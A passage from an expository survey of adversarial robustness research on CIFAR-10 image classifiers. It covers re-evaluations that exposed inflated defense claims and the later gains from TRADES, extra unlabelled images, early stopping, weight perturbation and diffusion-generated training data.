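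He did see progress, because all but three of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack, whereas earlier papers had often shown only that existing attacks failed. By the end of the essay he was less sure of his answer. He saw a good case that evaluations were improving, but almost all of them were still wrong.

Carlini blamed the difficulty of good evaluations and a shortage of experts to review the 50 to 100 defense papers each major conference was receiving. He also argued that researchers who spend six months on a defense have little reason to break it, since a broken defense is hard to publish. His explanation fits the failures, in which developers built a reasonable attack and stopped when it didn't work, but his essay isn't proof of their motives.

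### AutoAttack on published models

A month later, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They used the original weights where possible and otherwise retrained the models from their developers' code. Some developers did not reply or could not supply a model, so the study may have missed some of the worst cases.

AutoAttack gave a lower score than the model's original paper for 48 of the 49 models without randomness, a set that also covered other datasets and budgets. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The developers of the one exception had already tested it with 180 restarts of a PGD variant, and the two results differed by 0.03 points. The researchers also ran nine evaluations of randomized defenses, averaging 20 gradients per step. All nine scores fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

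The table below combines results from the three studies for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 or 0.031. For Bilateral Adversarial Training's best model and Feature Scattering, the claimed accuracy is the lowest white-box accuracy in the original paper. The figures for thermometer encoding and PixelDefend come from Athalye and colleagues. The figures for error-correcting codes and the class detectors, and the measured score of ME-Net alone, come from Tramèr and colleagues. The 7.40% figure comes from RobustBench. The rest come from Croce and Hein, who note that some original papers used only part of the test set.

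| Defense | Year | Claimed | Measured | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 2019 | 68.7% | 36.45% | 32.3 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 2019 | 62.5% | 59.53% | 3.0 |
| Feature Scattering | 2019 | 60.6% | 36.64% | 24.0 |
| Bilateral Adversarial Training, best model | 2018 | 59.3% | 26.93% | 32.4 |
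| Bilateral Adversarial Training, model on RobustBench | 2018 | 58.6% | 29.35% | 29.3 |
| Adversarial training after pre-training | 2019 | 57.4% | 54.92% | 2.5 |
| Sensible Adversarial Learning | 2019 | 57.23% | 34.22% | 23.0 |
| Error-correcting codes | 2019 | 57% | 5% | 52 |
| TRADES | 2019 | 56.43% | 53.08% | 3.4 |
| Unsupervised adversarial training | 2019 | 56.30% | 56.03% | 0.3 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss with adversarial training | 2020 | 55.0% | 43.48% | 11.5 |
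| Adversarially trained class detectors | 2020 | 55% | 37% | 18 |
| Local linearization | 2019 | 52.81% | 52.84% | 0.0 |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 2019 | 52.8% | 26.3% | 26.5 |
| K-winners-take-all | 2020 | 52.4% | 7.40% | 45.0 |
| JEM-10, a classifier that is also a generative model | 2020 | 47.6% | 9.92% | 37.7 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.0 |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% | 37 |
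| ME-Net alone | 2019 | 40.8% | 15% | 25.8 |
| Restricting the Hidden Space | 2019 | 32.32% | 0.28% | 32.0 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss alone | 2020 | 31.4% | 0.00% | 31.4 |
| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks | 2020 | 15.5% | 0.26% | 15.2 |

Two other models from 2020 rank at the bottom of RobustBench. Manifold Regularization has 1.35% robust accuracy, and ClusTR has 0.00%, the same as a network with no defense.

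AutoAttack did not settle whether a fixed test is enough to evaluate a defense. Tramèr and colleagues insisted that no automated tool could be sufficient. AutoAttack covered four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and it only partly defeated two that they had broken completely. It also can't test defenses that reject suspicious images. Still, without any adjustment, it would have exposed most of the inflated claims in the table before publication.

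### Two claims that passed the usual checks

Bilateral Adversarial Training and Feature Scattering are the most instructive failures, because their developers tried to rule out gradient masking. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) reported an average squared gradient of 3.8 for an adversarially trained network and 395 for an undefended one. They inferred that small gradients help to make a network robust, but small gradients can also make attacks fail without making the network robust. They explained that if the gradient is extremely small, gradient-based attacks will probably fail however many steps they take, which is close to a description of gradient masking.

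Wang and Zhang's method attacks each training image with one step towards the most confusing wrong class and also changes the label. When the wrong classes are equally likely, the correct class gets a target probability of 50% and each of the nine others gets about 5.6%. The best model was trained at a budget of 4/255 and kept 66.9% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The lowest result was 59.3% when Wang and Zhang tried two losses and up to 1,000 steps. They also checked for one of the five warning signs of gradient masking. Models trained at 8/255 kept at least 71% accuracy on images made to fool a second copy, and about 55% against attacks that used the model's own gradients. Attacks of the second kind should be stronger if gradients aren't masked, so they concluded that their models did not mask gradients. AutoAttack later reduced the best model's accuracy to 26.93%.

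The same two researchers then developed Feature Scattering. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019) describes an attack that ignores labels. It moves a whole batch of training images so that their internal features, taken together, end up as far as possible from those of the originals. Training on these images gave 70.5% under 20 steps of PGD and 68.6% under 100, and the paper presents this stability as evidence of robustness. The number of steps was the wrong thing to vary. Changing the loss mattered much more:

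| Attack on Feature Scattering | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy loss | 70.5% |
| PGD, 100 steps, cross-entropy loss | 68.6% |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 64.42% |
| PGD, 100 steps, Carlini–Wagner loss | 60.6% |
| APGD, logit-ratio loss, no target class | 48.96% |
| APGD, logit-ratio loss, nine target classes | 37.29% |
| AutoAttack | 36.64% |

The first, second and fourth rows come from the original paper, and the others from Croce and Hein. In the original results, switching from cross-entropy to the Carlini–Wagner loss already lowered accuracy by 8 points at 100 steps, whereas it slightly raised the accuracy of the Mądry-style network in the same comparison. A gap like that means one attack missed adversarial examples, but it doesn't show how many the other missed. Targeting each wrong class separately, as MultiTargeted does, accounts for almost 12 points of the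 remaining drop.

### Partial losses and total collapses

Croce and Hein tested 28 deterministic CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255 or 0.031. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of all but one. Seventeen lost between 0.27 and 5.74 points, with a median of about 3, and the other ten lost more than 11. A loss of about three points, like the 2017 network's, was therefore normal for an honest evaluation at the time and is only weak evidence against a method, whereas a loss of twenty points means that the original attack was not working.

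Six of those ten kept a good part of their robustness. Adversarial Interpolation, Feature Scattering, Sensible Adversarial Learning and the two Bilateral models kept between 27% and 37% robust accuracy, and the Max-Mahalanobis network with adversarial training kept 43.48%. An undefended network scores 0.0%, so these training methods add some robustness, but less than plain PGD training, the baseline they were supposed to improve on.

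The remaining four lost nearly all their robust accuracy, for different reasons. Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks fell to 2.06% under AutoAttack's ordinary cross-entropy attack alone, and Restricting the Hidden Space fell to 8.16%. Gradients worked well enough on these two models that stronger versions of familiar attacks would have exposed them. The Max-Mahalanobis network without adversarial training kept 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack but 0.00% under the targeted one. It is trained to place each image near a fixed point for its class, not to minimize cross-entropy, so cross-entropy is a poor loss for attacking it. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the distance to those points directly, accuracy fell below 0.5%. For the fourth defense, k-winners-take-all, the black-box Square Attack was needed to expose the jumps in the network's output.

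### What the survivors had in common

By the original claims, 18 of the other 27 models were more robust than the 2017 network, but only ten were more robust under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein observed that the most robust models all used variations or fine-tuning of adversarial training. The best of them also learned from extra images. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon and colleagues, 2019) reached 59.53% and unsupervised adversarial training reached 56.03%, both using unlabelled images. Thermometer encoding and ME-Net had shown that adversarial training alone did not guarantee robustness, since the training had to use an attack that worked on the finished model.

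For each of the ten survivors, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was within 4 points of accuracy under the targeted attack. The gap was between 20 and 40 points for Adversarial Interpolation, Feature Scattering, Sensible Adversarial Learning and the Bilateral models. Comparing the two losses would have been a quick test for weak defenses, but it would have missed the Jacobian model, which fails under both attacks.

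Almost undiminished clean accuracy was another sign, at the time, that a model's high reported robustness was usually overstated. The ten survivors labelled between 84.92% and 89.69% of unmodified images correctly. Six of the 28 models exceeded 90%, and all six lost more than 15 points of robust accuracy when attacked again. Later work achieved both, and the 2024 leader on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

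### Two versions of the record

Three of the fallen defenses would have held the record when they appeared: thermometer encoding and, once that claim had collapsed, Bilateral Adversarial Training and then Feature Scattering (by its 70.5% under PGD). Adversarial Interpolation followed two months after Feature Scattering and came close, with 68.7%. All four are less robust than the 2017 network. A graph of the best claims therefore looks very different from a graph of the best re-measured scores:

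| Year | Highest claim that year | Best re-measured score so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 47.04%, Mądry and colleagues | 44.04%, Mądry and colleagues |
| 2018 | 80%, thermometer encoding | 44.04%, Mądry and colleagues |
| 2019 | 70.5%, Feature Scattering | 59.53%, Carmon and colleagues |

Claimed scores jump by 33 points in 2018 and then fall. Re-measured scores stay flat in 2018 and rise by 15.5 points in 2019, first with TRADES at 53.08%, then with pre-training at 54.92% and extra unlabelled images at 59.53%. Without thermometer encoding, which lasted only months, the claimed scores look more plausible but are still years ahead of the re-measured ones. No model whose score held up when re-measured passed 70.5% until 2023, and none has yet reached 80%.

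## Did progress stall in 2019 and 2020?

AutoAttack scores on RobustBench, which are unaffected by the inflated claims of those years, rose quickly in early 2019 and then hardly moved for more than a year. The pause ended in April 2020 for networks trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and in October 2020 for networks that also used extra real images. In the first group, TRADES reached 53.08% in January 2019, a network from February 2020 reached 53.42%, and papers first posted in April and October 2020 reached 56.17% and 57.20%. In the second group, the best score rose from 59.53% in May 2019 to only 60.04% before jumping to 65.88% in October 2020.

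### What TRADES changed

Plain adversarial training uses only attacked images and trains the network to label them correctly. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into clean error and what they call boundary error, the share of images that the network labels correctly but that an attacker can push across a decision boundary. The TRADES network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 84.92%, or a clean error of 15.08%, and a boundary error of 31.84%.

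Lowering one of the two errors can raise the other, as a toy example in the paper shows. Points are spaced evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label switches every $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows this pattern makes no mistakes on unmodified points, but every point lies within $\varepsilon$ of the opposite label, so an attacker always succeeds and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that answers "positive" everywhere is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

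TRADES trains on a separate term for each error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\!\left[-\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for image $x$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log(p_c/q_c)$, is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they diverge. The first term rewards correct labels on unmodified images. The second penalizes any change in the network's answer inside the L-infinity ball, whether or not the original answer was right. PGD finds the $\delta$ that makes the second term largest. It cannot start from the image itself, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero there, so the method adds a tiny amount of random noise before the first step.

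The constant $\beta$ controls the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. On an 18-layer network, Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5, which increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.68% to 50.64% and cut clean accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72%. They used 6 for the network that RobustBench lists. The second term does not contain the label $y$, which became important a few months later, when researchers began to train on unlabelled images.

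### Why robust learning may need more images

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues offered a theoretical reason for low robust accuracy. They constructed a classification problem in which a robust classifier exists but takes far more examples to learn than an accurate one. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues built on this problem in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

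Suppose each example $x$ consists of $d$ numbers and has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The example is $y\mu$ plus random noise, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector with entries of $+1$ or $-1$. The noise in each number has variance $\sigma^2$ and is much larger than the signal, so a classifier has to combine many numbers. A simple learner averages $y_i x_i$ over $n$ examples to get $\hat\theta$, and labels a new example by the sign of $\hat\theta \cdot x$. Each entry of $\hat\theta$ equals the corresponding entry of $\mu$ plus noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

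On unmodified examples, the leftover errors help as often as they hurt, and across thousands of numbers they largely cancel. An attacker who can shift every number by $\varepsilon$ prevents this by pushing each one in the direction that $\hat\theta$ weights against the correct label. The push lowers the score by $\varepsilon \sum_j |\hat\theta_j|$, in which errors add up whatever their sign. When leftover noise dominates, that sum is about $0.8\,d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, while the score in favour of the correct label averages about $d$. The classifier therefore withstands the attack only if

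$$0.8\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} < 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n > 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2.$$

Carmon and colleagues set $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d\,n_0}$, so that $n_0$ examples are enough for a clean error of at most one third. Robustness then takes roughly $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many examples, which is about 60 times as many if $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 and $d$ is a million times $n_0$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a better method would not help much. With fewer than $n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}/(8\log d)$ examples, any learner has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$, which is close to random guessing when $d$ is large.

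The theorem assumes Gaussian data, so it cannot prove that CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, is too small. But it is consistent with the behavior of the 2017 network, whose main weakness was generalizing to new images.

### Pre-training and pseudo-labels

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika applied this idea in early 2019 by adversarially training a network on human-labeled ImageNet images and then continuing on CIFAR-10. Their model scores 54.92% on RobustBench, nearly two points above TRADES. In their own test, a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts lowered its accuracy to 52.9%, but they used only 1,000 images, a tenth of the test set. A sample that size has a margin of error of about three points, so the two figures are compatible.

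Carmon and colleagues noticed that labels might not be the scarce ingredient. Robustness requires a network's answer to stay the same around natural images, and an ordinary classifier can supply a good enough answer to hold fixed. In May 2019 they described a procedure that they called robust self-training:

1. Train a classifier to recognize the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh, "none of these".
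2. Apply it to 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 came, and keep the 50,000 best matches for each class, leaving out anything close to a test image.
3. Label these 500,000 images with an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The results are called pseudo-labels.
4. Train a new network on all 550,000 images with the TRADES loss.

Under the strongest attack that Carmon and colleagues tried, the network had 62.5% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES network. A network trained on the same extra images, but with standard training instead of adversarial training, had a clean accuracy of 96.4% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

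An experiment on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, measured how much of the benefit of extra data came from the images and how much from their labels. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with 73,000 labelled training images. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised it to 86.0%, and using the true labels instead raised it only to 86.4%. The group also proved that $n_0$ labelled examples suffice in the Gaussian problem if the learner has enough unlabelled ones.

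Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues independently had the same idea in the same month. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also used unlabelled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, but its network ranks below Carmon and colleagues' on RobustBench. For the next 17 months, nobody improved on Carmon and colleagues' result by more than about half a percentage point.

### Robust overfitting

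During the pause, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that researchers had been losing accuracy by training for too long. They repeated the 2017 experiment with a wide residual network and measured its robust accuracy throughout 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. They cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% just after the first cut, then fell to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs.

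The drop of 8.2 points equals about 820 test images. Meanwhile, the network's robust accuracy on its training images kept rising, and its clean accuracy on the test set rose from 86.1% to 86.6%, so researchers who tracked only those two measures would have missed the drop.

Rice and colleagues named the effect robust overfitting. It is surprising because ordinary image classifiers usually improve, or at least do not get worse, when training continues long after they fit every training image. The drop also appeared on SVHN (6.6 points), on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes (6.7 points), and on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255 (22.8 points). Lowering the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent the drop and led to a lower peak robust accuracy. Wider networks also overfitted but reached higher peaks.

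The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means saving the network at intervals and keeping the most robust version. With early stopping, plain adversarial training scored 57.7% under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, slightly more than the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Under a somewhat stronger PGD attack used by Rice and colleagues, plain adversarial training scored 56.8% and TRADES scored 55.0%. TRADES had already benefited from early stopping, since its released code ends training one epoch after the first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues ran that code on the longer 2017 schedule, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%.

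Choosing the best version by its accuracy on the test images gives away information about the test. The group therefore set aside 1,000 training images, chose by those instead, and lost only 0.2 points. They also tried other standard cures for overfitting on an 18-layer network:

| Remedy | Robust accuracy at the end | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, using 1,000 held-out images | 53.1% | 53.3% |
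| Penalty on the absolute size of the weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| Penalty on the squared size of the weights | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout, which masks a square of each image | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of images and labels | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 extra images | 52.9% | 59.8% |

These are PGD scores, so they are a few points higher than AutoAttack scores would be. Only training with the extra images clearly beat early stopping alone, and it still required early stopping because accuracy swung by several points from one epoch to the next.

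"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" (2020) concluded that plain adversarial training with early stopping could match "virtually all" recent improvements on it. The paper's best network, a WRN-34-20, scores 53.42% on RobustBench, barely more than TRADES, which used a network half as wide. If that conclusion is right, the new algorithms of the previous two years had added almost nothing.

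### How much of the early gain was tuning?

Early stopping cannot be the whole explanation. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that Rice and colleagues' plain networks were more robust than the 2017 original even without early stopping. They also compared 21 published methods and found that their training settings differed widely. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, varied by a factor of five.

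Small choices of this kind mattered as much as new methods. A slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Replacing the usual optimizer with Adam cut the AutoAttack score of an 18-layer network from 48.51% to 44.04%. Robust accuracy differed by about 5 points between the settings in the TRADES code and those of Rice and colleagues. A paper that compared its own well-tuned network with another's poorly tuned one could therefore report a gain even if its new method had no effect.

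Plain adversarial training got much better without any change to the objective:

| Training method | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 2017 | WRN-34-10 | 44.04% |
| Plain, "robustness" software library, October 2019 | ResNet-50 | 49.25% |
| Plain, Pang and colleagues' default settings | WRN-34-10 | 52.19% |
| Plain, with slightly softened labels | WRN-34-10 | 53.00% |
| TRADES, January 2019 | WRN-34-10 | 53.08% |

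TRADES beat the 2017 network by 9.04 points. Pang and colleagues recovered 8.15 of those points with the same architecture and the original loss, using better settings and early stopping. Most of the apparent advance of January 2019 therefore did not depend on the new loss.

Progress partly stalled. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained WRN-28-10 networks with identical settings and early stopping. Plain adversarial training averaged 50.80% over ten runs, with a spread of 0.23 points, and TRADES reached 51.91%. They presented this as evidence against Rice and colleagues' claim that the two methods were equal. The advantage of about one point is too large to be noise, but it is much smaller than nine points. Pang and colleagues later improved TRADES by retraining it with better settings, and RobustBench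 lists their WRN-34-20 at 54.39%.

### Perturbing the weights

Early stopping avoids robust overfitting by skipping the second half of training. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), Wu, Xia and Wang looked for a way to keep training without overfitting. After 200 epochs, their 18-layer network correctly classified 84% of the training images under PGD attack but only 43% of the test images. Ordinary training leaves a gap of less than 10 points between training and test accuracy. Early stopping kept the gap small, but accuracy on attacked training images was only about 60%.

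They suspected that the loss was too sensitive to the exact values of the weights. A small change in the weights raises the loss much more in a sharp valley of the loss than in a flat one. In their measurements, the valley sharpened as the gap widened during training. TRADES, early stopping and Carmon and colleagues' extra images all gave flatter valleys and smaller gaps than plain training. Because this was only a correlation, they then flattened the valley directly to test whether that would shrink the gap.

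Their method attacks the network's weights as well as its images:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{v} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta_i \in \Delta(x_i)} L(\theta + v,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|\theta_l\| \ \text{ for each layer } l.$$

All images in a batch share the weight perturbation $v$, while each image has its own $\delta_i$. The limit on $v$ is proportional to the size of each layer's weights, because multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten can leave the network's output unchanged. For each update, the method attacks the images with PGD, then moves the weights one step in the direction that raises the average loss on the attacked images. It computes the training gradient at the shifted weights, applies the update and removes the shift.

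On a WRN-34-10, the method reached 56.17%, 3.1 points more than TRADES with the same architecture. With extra real data, it reached 60.04% on a WRN-28-10, only 0.5 points more than Carmon and colleagues had achieved with the same architecture. The smaller gain makes sense if the method works mainly by preventing overfitting, since the half a million extra images already prevent part of it. Experiments in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) support this explanation. Small weight perturbations raised the peak robust accuracy somewhat and large ones lowered it, and most of the benefit came from suppressing robust overfitting.

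### The combination of October 2020

Gowal and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, did not propose a new method. They trained more than 150 networks to measure the effect of known ingredients, then combined the best ones. The table gives the effect of each change on a WRN-28-10, measured separately:

| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: plain adversarial training | 50.80% | 58.41% |
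| TRADES loss | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| SiLU activation | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| More extra images in each batch | – | +0.95 |
| A new selection of extra images | – | +0.71 |

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the parameters, $\theta'$, and nudges it towards the current ones after every update:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta.$$

With $\tau = 0.995$, the copy is roughly an average over the last 200 updates, and it is used to classify test images. Its robust accuracy stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so early stopping was less likely to miss the peak. An activation function transforms the output of each artificial neuron. The usual one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, which gives it a sharp corner, while SiLU is a smooth curve of similar shape. Other smooth functions did not help consistently.

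Gowal and colleagues got the best results when extra images made up 70% of each batch instead of half. They also repeated Carmon and colleagues' selection with a different classifier. Robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 of the newly selected images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. The last difference is within the noise between runs, so the second half million added nothing measurable. As the set grew, it included images that looked less and less like the ten classes.

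Size was the other ingredient. The largest network, a WRN-70-16, has 267 million parameters, against 36 million for a WRN-28-10. It scored 57.20% without added images and 65.88% with them. (The group's own combination of attacks lowered these to 57.14% and 65.87%.) Comparing networks of equal size shows what the extra parameters contributed. Against the previous results that Gowal and colleagues cited, 53.74% and 59.53%, the gains divide as follows:

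| Source of the gain | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Better training at equal size | 3.12 points | 3.27 points |
| Larger network | 0.34 points | 3.08 points |
| Total | 3.46 points | 6.35 points |

The left column starts from a WRN-34-20 and the right from a WRN-28-10, so part of the contrast comes from the larger jump in parameters on the right. Even so, the left column shows that a bigger network gained little once training was already good and used only the original 50,000 images.

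Those totals slightly overstate the new networks' gains. Gowal and colleagues wrote that they had passed 60% for the first time, but the weight-perturbation network trained with extra images scores 60.04% on RobustBench, and its counterpart trained without them scores 56.17%. Compared with those two, the new networks gained 5.84 points with extra images and 1.03 points without. Only the series with extra images made a large jump in October 2020.

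### How long was each series flat?

The dates below are those on which the papers first appeared, and the scores are AutoAttack results:

| Date | CIFAR-10 only | With extra real data |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 53.08%, TRADES | |
| Early 2019 | | 54.92%, ImageNet pre-training |
| May 2019 | | 59.53%, Carmon and colleagues |
| February 2020 | 53.42%, Rice and colleagues | |
| April 2020 | 56.17%, weight perturbation | 60.04%, weight perturbation |
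| October 2020 | 57.20%, Gowal and colleagues | 65.88%, Gowal and colleagues |

Without added images, accuracy stayed flat for 15 months, from January 2019 to April 2020. With extra real data, it stayed flat for 17 months, from May 2019 to October 2020, if the half-point gain from weight perturbation is ignored. The stall without added images looked longer to researchers at the time. Gowal and colleagues still gave 53.74%, from another 2020 method, as the best earlier result without added images, which would make that stall 21 months long.

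They also described the slowdown most plainly, writing that "progress over the past two years has been slow". Two years overstated its length, since most of the rise since 2017 had come between January and May 2019. In February 2020, Rice and colleagues had complained more sharply that the new algorithms were no better than an old one whose training was stopped at the right time.

Robust accuracy began rising again for networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone when researchers controlled overfitting better. For networks trained with extra images, it rose again when researchers combined a larger network with several small improvements. Gowal and colleagues described their result as an accumulation of small factors and thought further progress might need "fundamentally new techniques".

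That caution was justified for training on the original 50,000 images. The best such score on RobustBench rose from 57.20% in October 2020 to 57.71% in November 2021, 58.04% in 2022 and 58.09% with a 2024 paper. That is less than one point in about four years, a much longer plateau than the one of 2019. Efficiency did improve, since the 58.04% network is a WRN-34-10, far smaller than the WRN-70-16 it overtook. Every higher score on the leaderboard comes from a network trained on additional real or generated images.

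## How did generated training images lift the record above 70 percent?

Between March 2021 and August 2023, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 65.88% to 71.07%. Most of that rise came from networks trained on generated images. Researchers trained a generative model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, used it to produce millions more, and adversarially trained networks on the original and generated images together. The first network to pass 70% with a score that held up appeared in February 2023 and used 50 million generated images.

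### From 50,000 images to a million

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, described the procedure in March 2021, and the later records rest on variations of it:

1. Train a generative model on the CIFAR-10 training images and nothing else. The group used a published denoising diffusion probabilistic model, or DDPM, after confirming with its developers that they had used no other pictures. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.
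2. Sample five million images from it.
3. Train an ordinary, non-robust classifier on CIFAR-10 and let it label the generated images. The group's classifier gets 95.68% of the test images right.
4. For each of the ten classes, keep the 100,000 images on which that classifier is most confident. One million images remain.
5. Train a new network adversarially on batches with seven generated images for every three real ones.

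Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, wrote the last step as a weighted sum. If $\alpha$ is the share of real images and $\hat y(x)$ is the label from the ordinary classifier, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\!\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\!\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, \hat y(x))\right].$$

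When $\alpha = 1$, this is the 2017 method. In practice, both papers used the TRADES loss with ten PGD steps for real and generated images.

An epoch still means 50,000 images when generated images are added. Over 800 epochs, with three real images for every seven generated ones, the network trains on 12 million real and 28 million generated images, counting repeats. Each real image appears 240 times instead of 800, and each generated image appears 28 times.

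### Why a generator without new data can help

The generator's only information about cats or ships comes from the same 50,000 pictures. Generated images had also helped little in ordinary training. Rebuffi and colleagues cite an earlier attempt on ImageNet that improved accuracy by only 0.2 points, even when a prediction counted as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses.

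Robust training needs far more images than ordinary training does. A diffusion model generates the extra images, and an ordinary classifier labels them. Carmon and colleagues' robust self-training used the same approach with a collection of photographs instead of generated images.

For this to work, the new images must differ from the old ones. Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 images from each of several sources and looked up each one's nearest neighbour, measured by the internal features of an image-recognition network. The neighbour could be one of 10,000 training images, one of the 10,000 test images, or another image from the same source:

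| Source | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to another image from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp, which blends two training images | 95.93% | 0.32% | 3.75% |
| CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another | 84.04% | 4.45% | 11.51% |
| BigGAN, an older kind of generator | 11.53% | 10.51% | 77.96% |
| DDPM | 21.79% | 20.16% | 58.05% |
| Real images from 80 Million Tiny Images | 30.12% | 29.20% | 40.68% |

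A generator that copied its training set would produce images much closer to training images than to test images. The DDPM's images are almost equally likely to be near a training image or a test image. BigGAN's images mostly resemble one another, which suggests too little variety. These distances are only a rough guide, and Gowal and colleagues acknowledged the same about a similar measurement of their own.

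Training on generated images alone is a more direct test, and in two studies DDPM images gave higher robust accuracy than the real images the DDPM had learned from. Gowal and colleagues reached 58.43% with only DDPM images on a WRN-28-10, which averages 54.44% with the real training set. BigGAN images gave 43.34%. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, who had the same idea independently, found a similar gap on an 18-layer network in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), reaching 53.1% with a million DDPM images and 48.7% with the 50,000 real ones.

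The labels on the generated images can be quite poor. When Gowal and colleagues labelled the images with a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate, a WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% with the better labels.

### What theory adds

Even poor generated images can improve robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training images of each class and drew a million samples, which look like coloured blurs. When real images made up 80% of each batch, adding these samples raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, about as much as the TRADES loss had contributed in 2020.

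Generated data provably works as well as real data for a network of unlimited capacity if three conditions hold. The classifier that labels the images must be correct on every realistic image. The generator must never produce an unrealistic image that lies within the budget of a realistic one but gets a different label. The generator must also have some chance of producing every realistic image. Under these conditions, blurry images do no harm, because a large enough network can fit them without changing its predictions on other images. A smaller network lacks the spare capacity to do this, so it needs a generator whose images are distributed like real ones.

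The theorem better explains why the blurry Gaussian samples did no harm than why they helped. A million samples from a Gaussian will contain almost no realistic images, so the third condition holds at best in the limit of far more samples than any training run uses.

Sehwag and colleagues asked how much robustness carries over from generated images to real ones. Let $\mathrm{Rob}(h, D)$ be the average distance from an image drawn from the distribution $D$ to the nearest input that the classifier $h$ gets wrong. If $\tilde D$ is the generator's distribution and has the same share of each class, then

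$$\left|\mathrm{Rob}(h, \tilde D) - \mathrm{Rob}(h, D)\right| \le W(D, \tilde D).$$

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance achievable by pairing real images with generated images of the same class. The proof mainly uses the triangle inequality. If a generated image is 3 units from its real partner and 5 units from the nearest misclassified input, that input is at most 8 units from the real image. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two images' distances to their nearest misclassified inputs differ by at most 3. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

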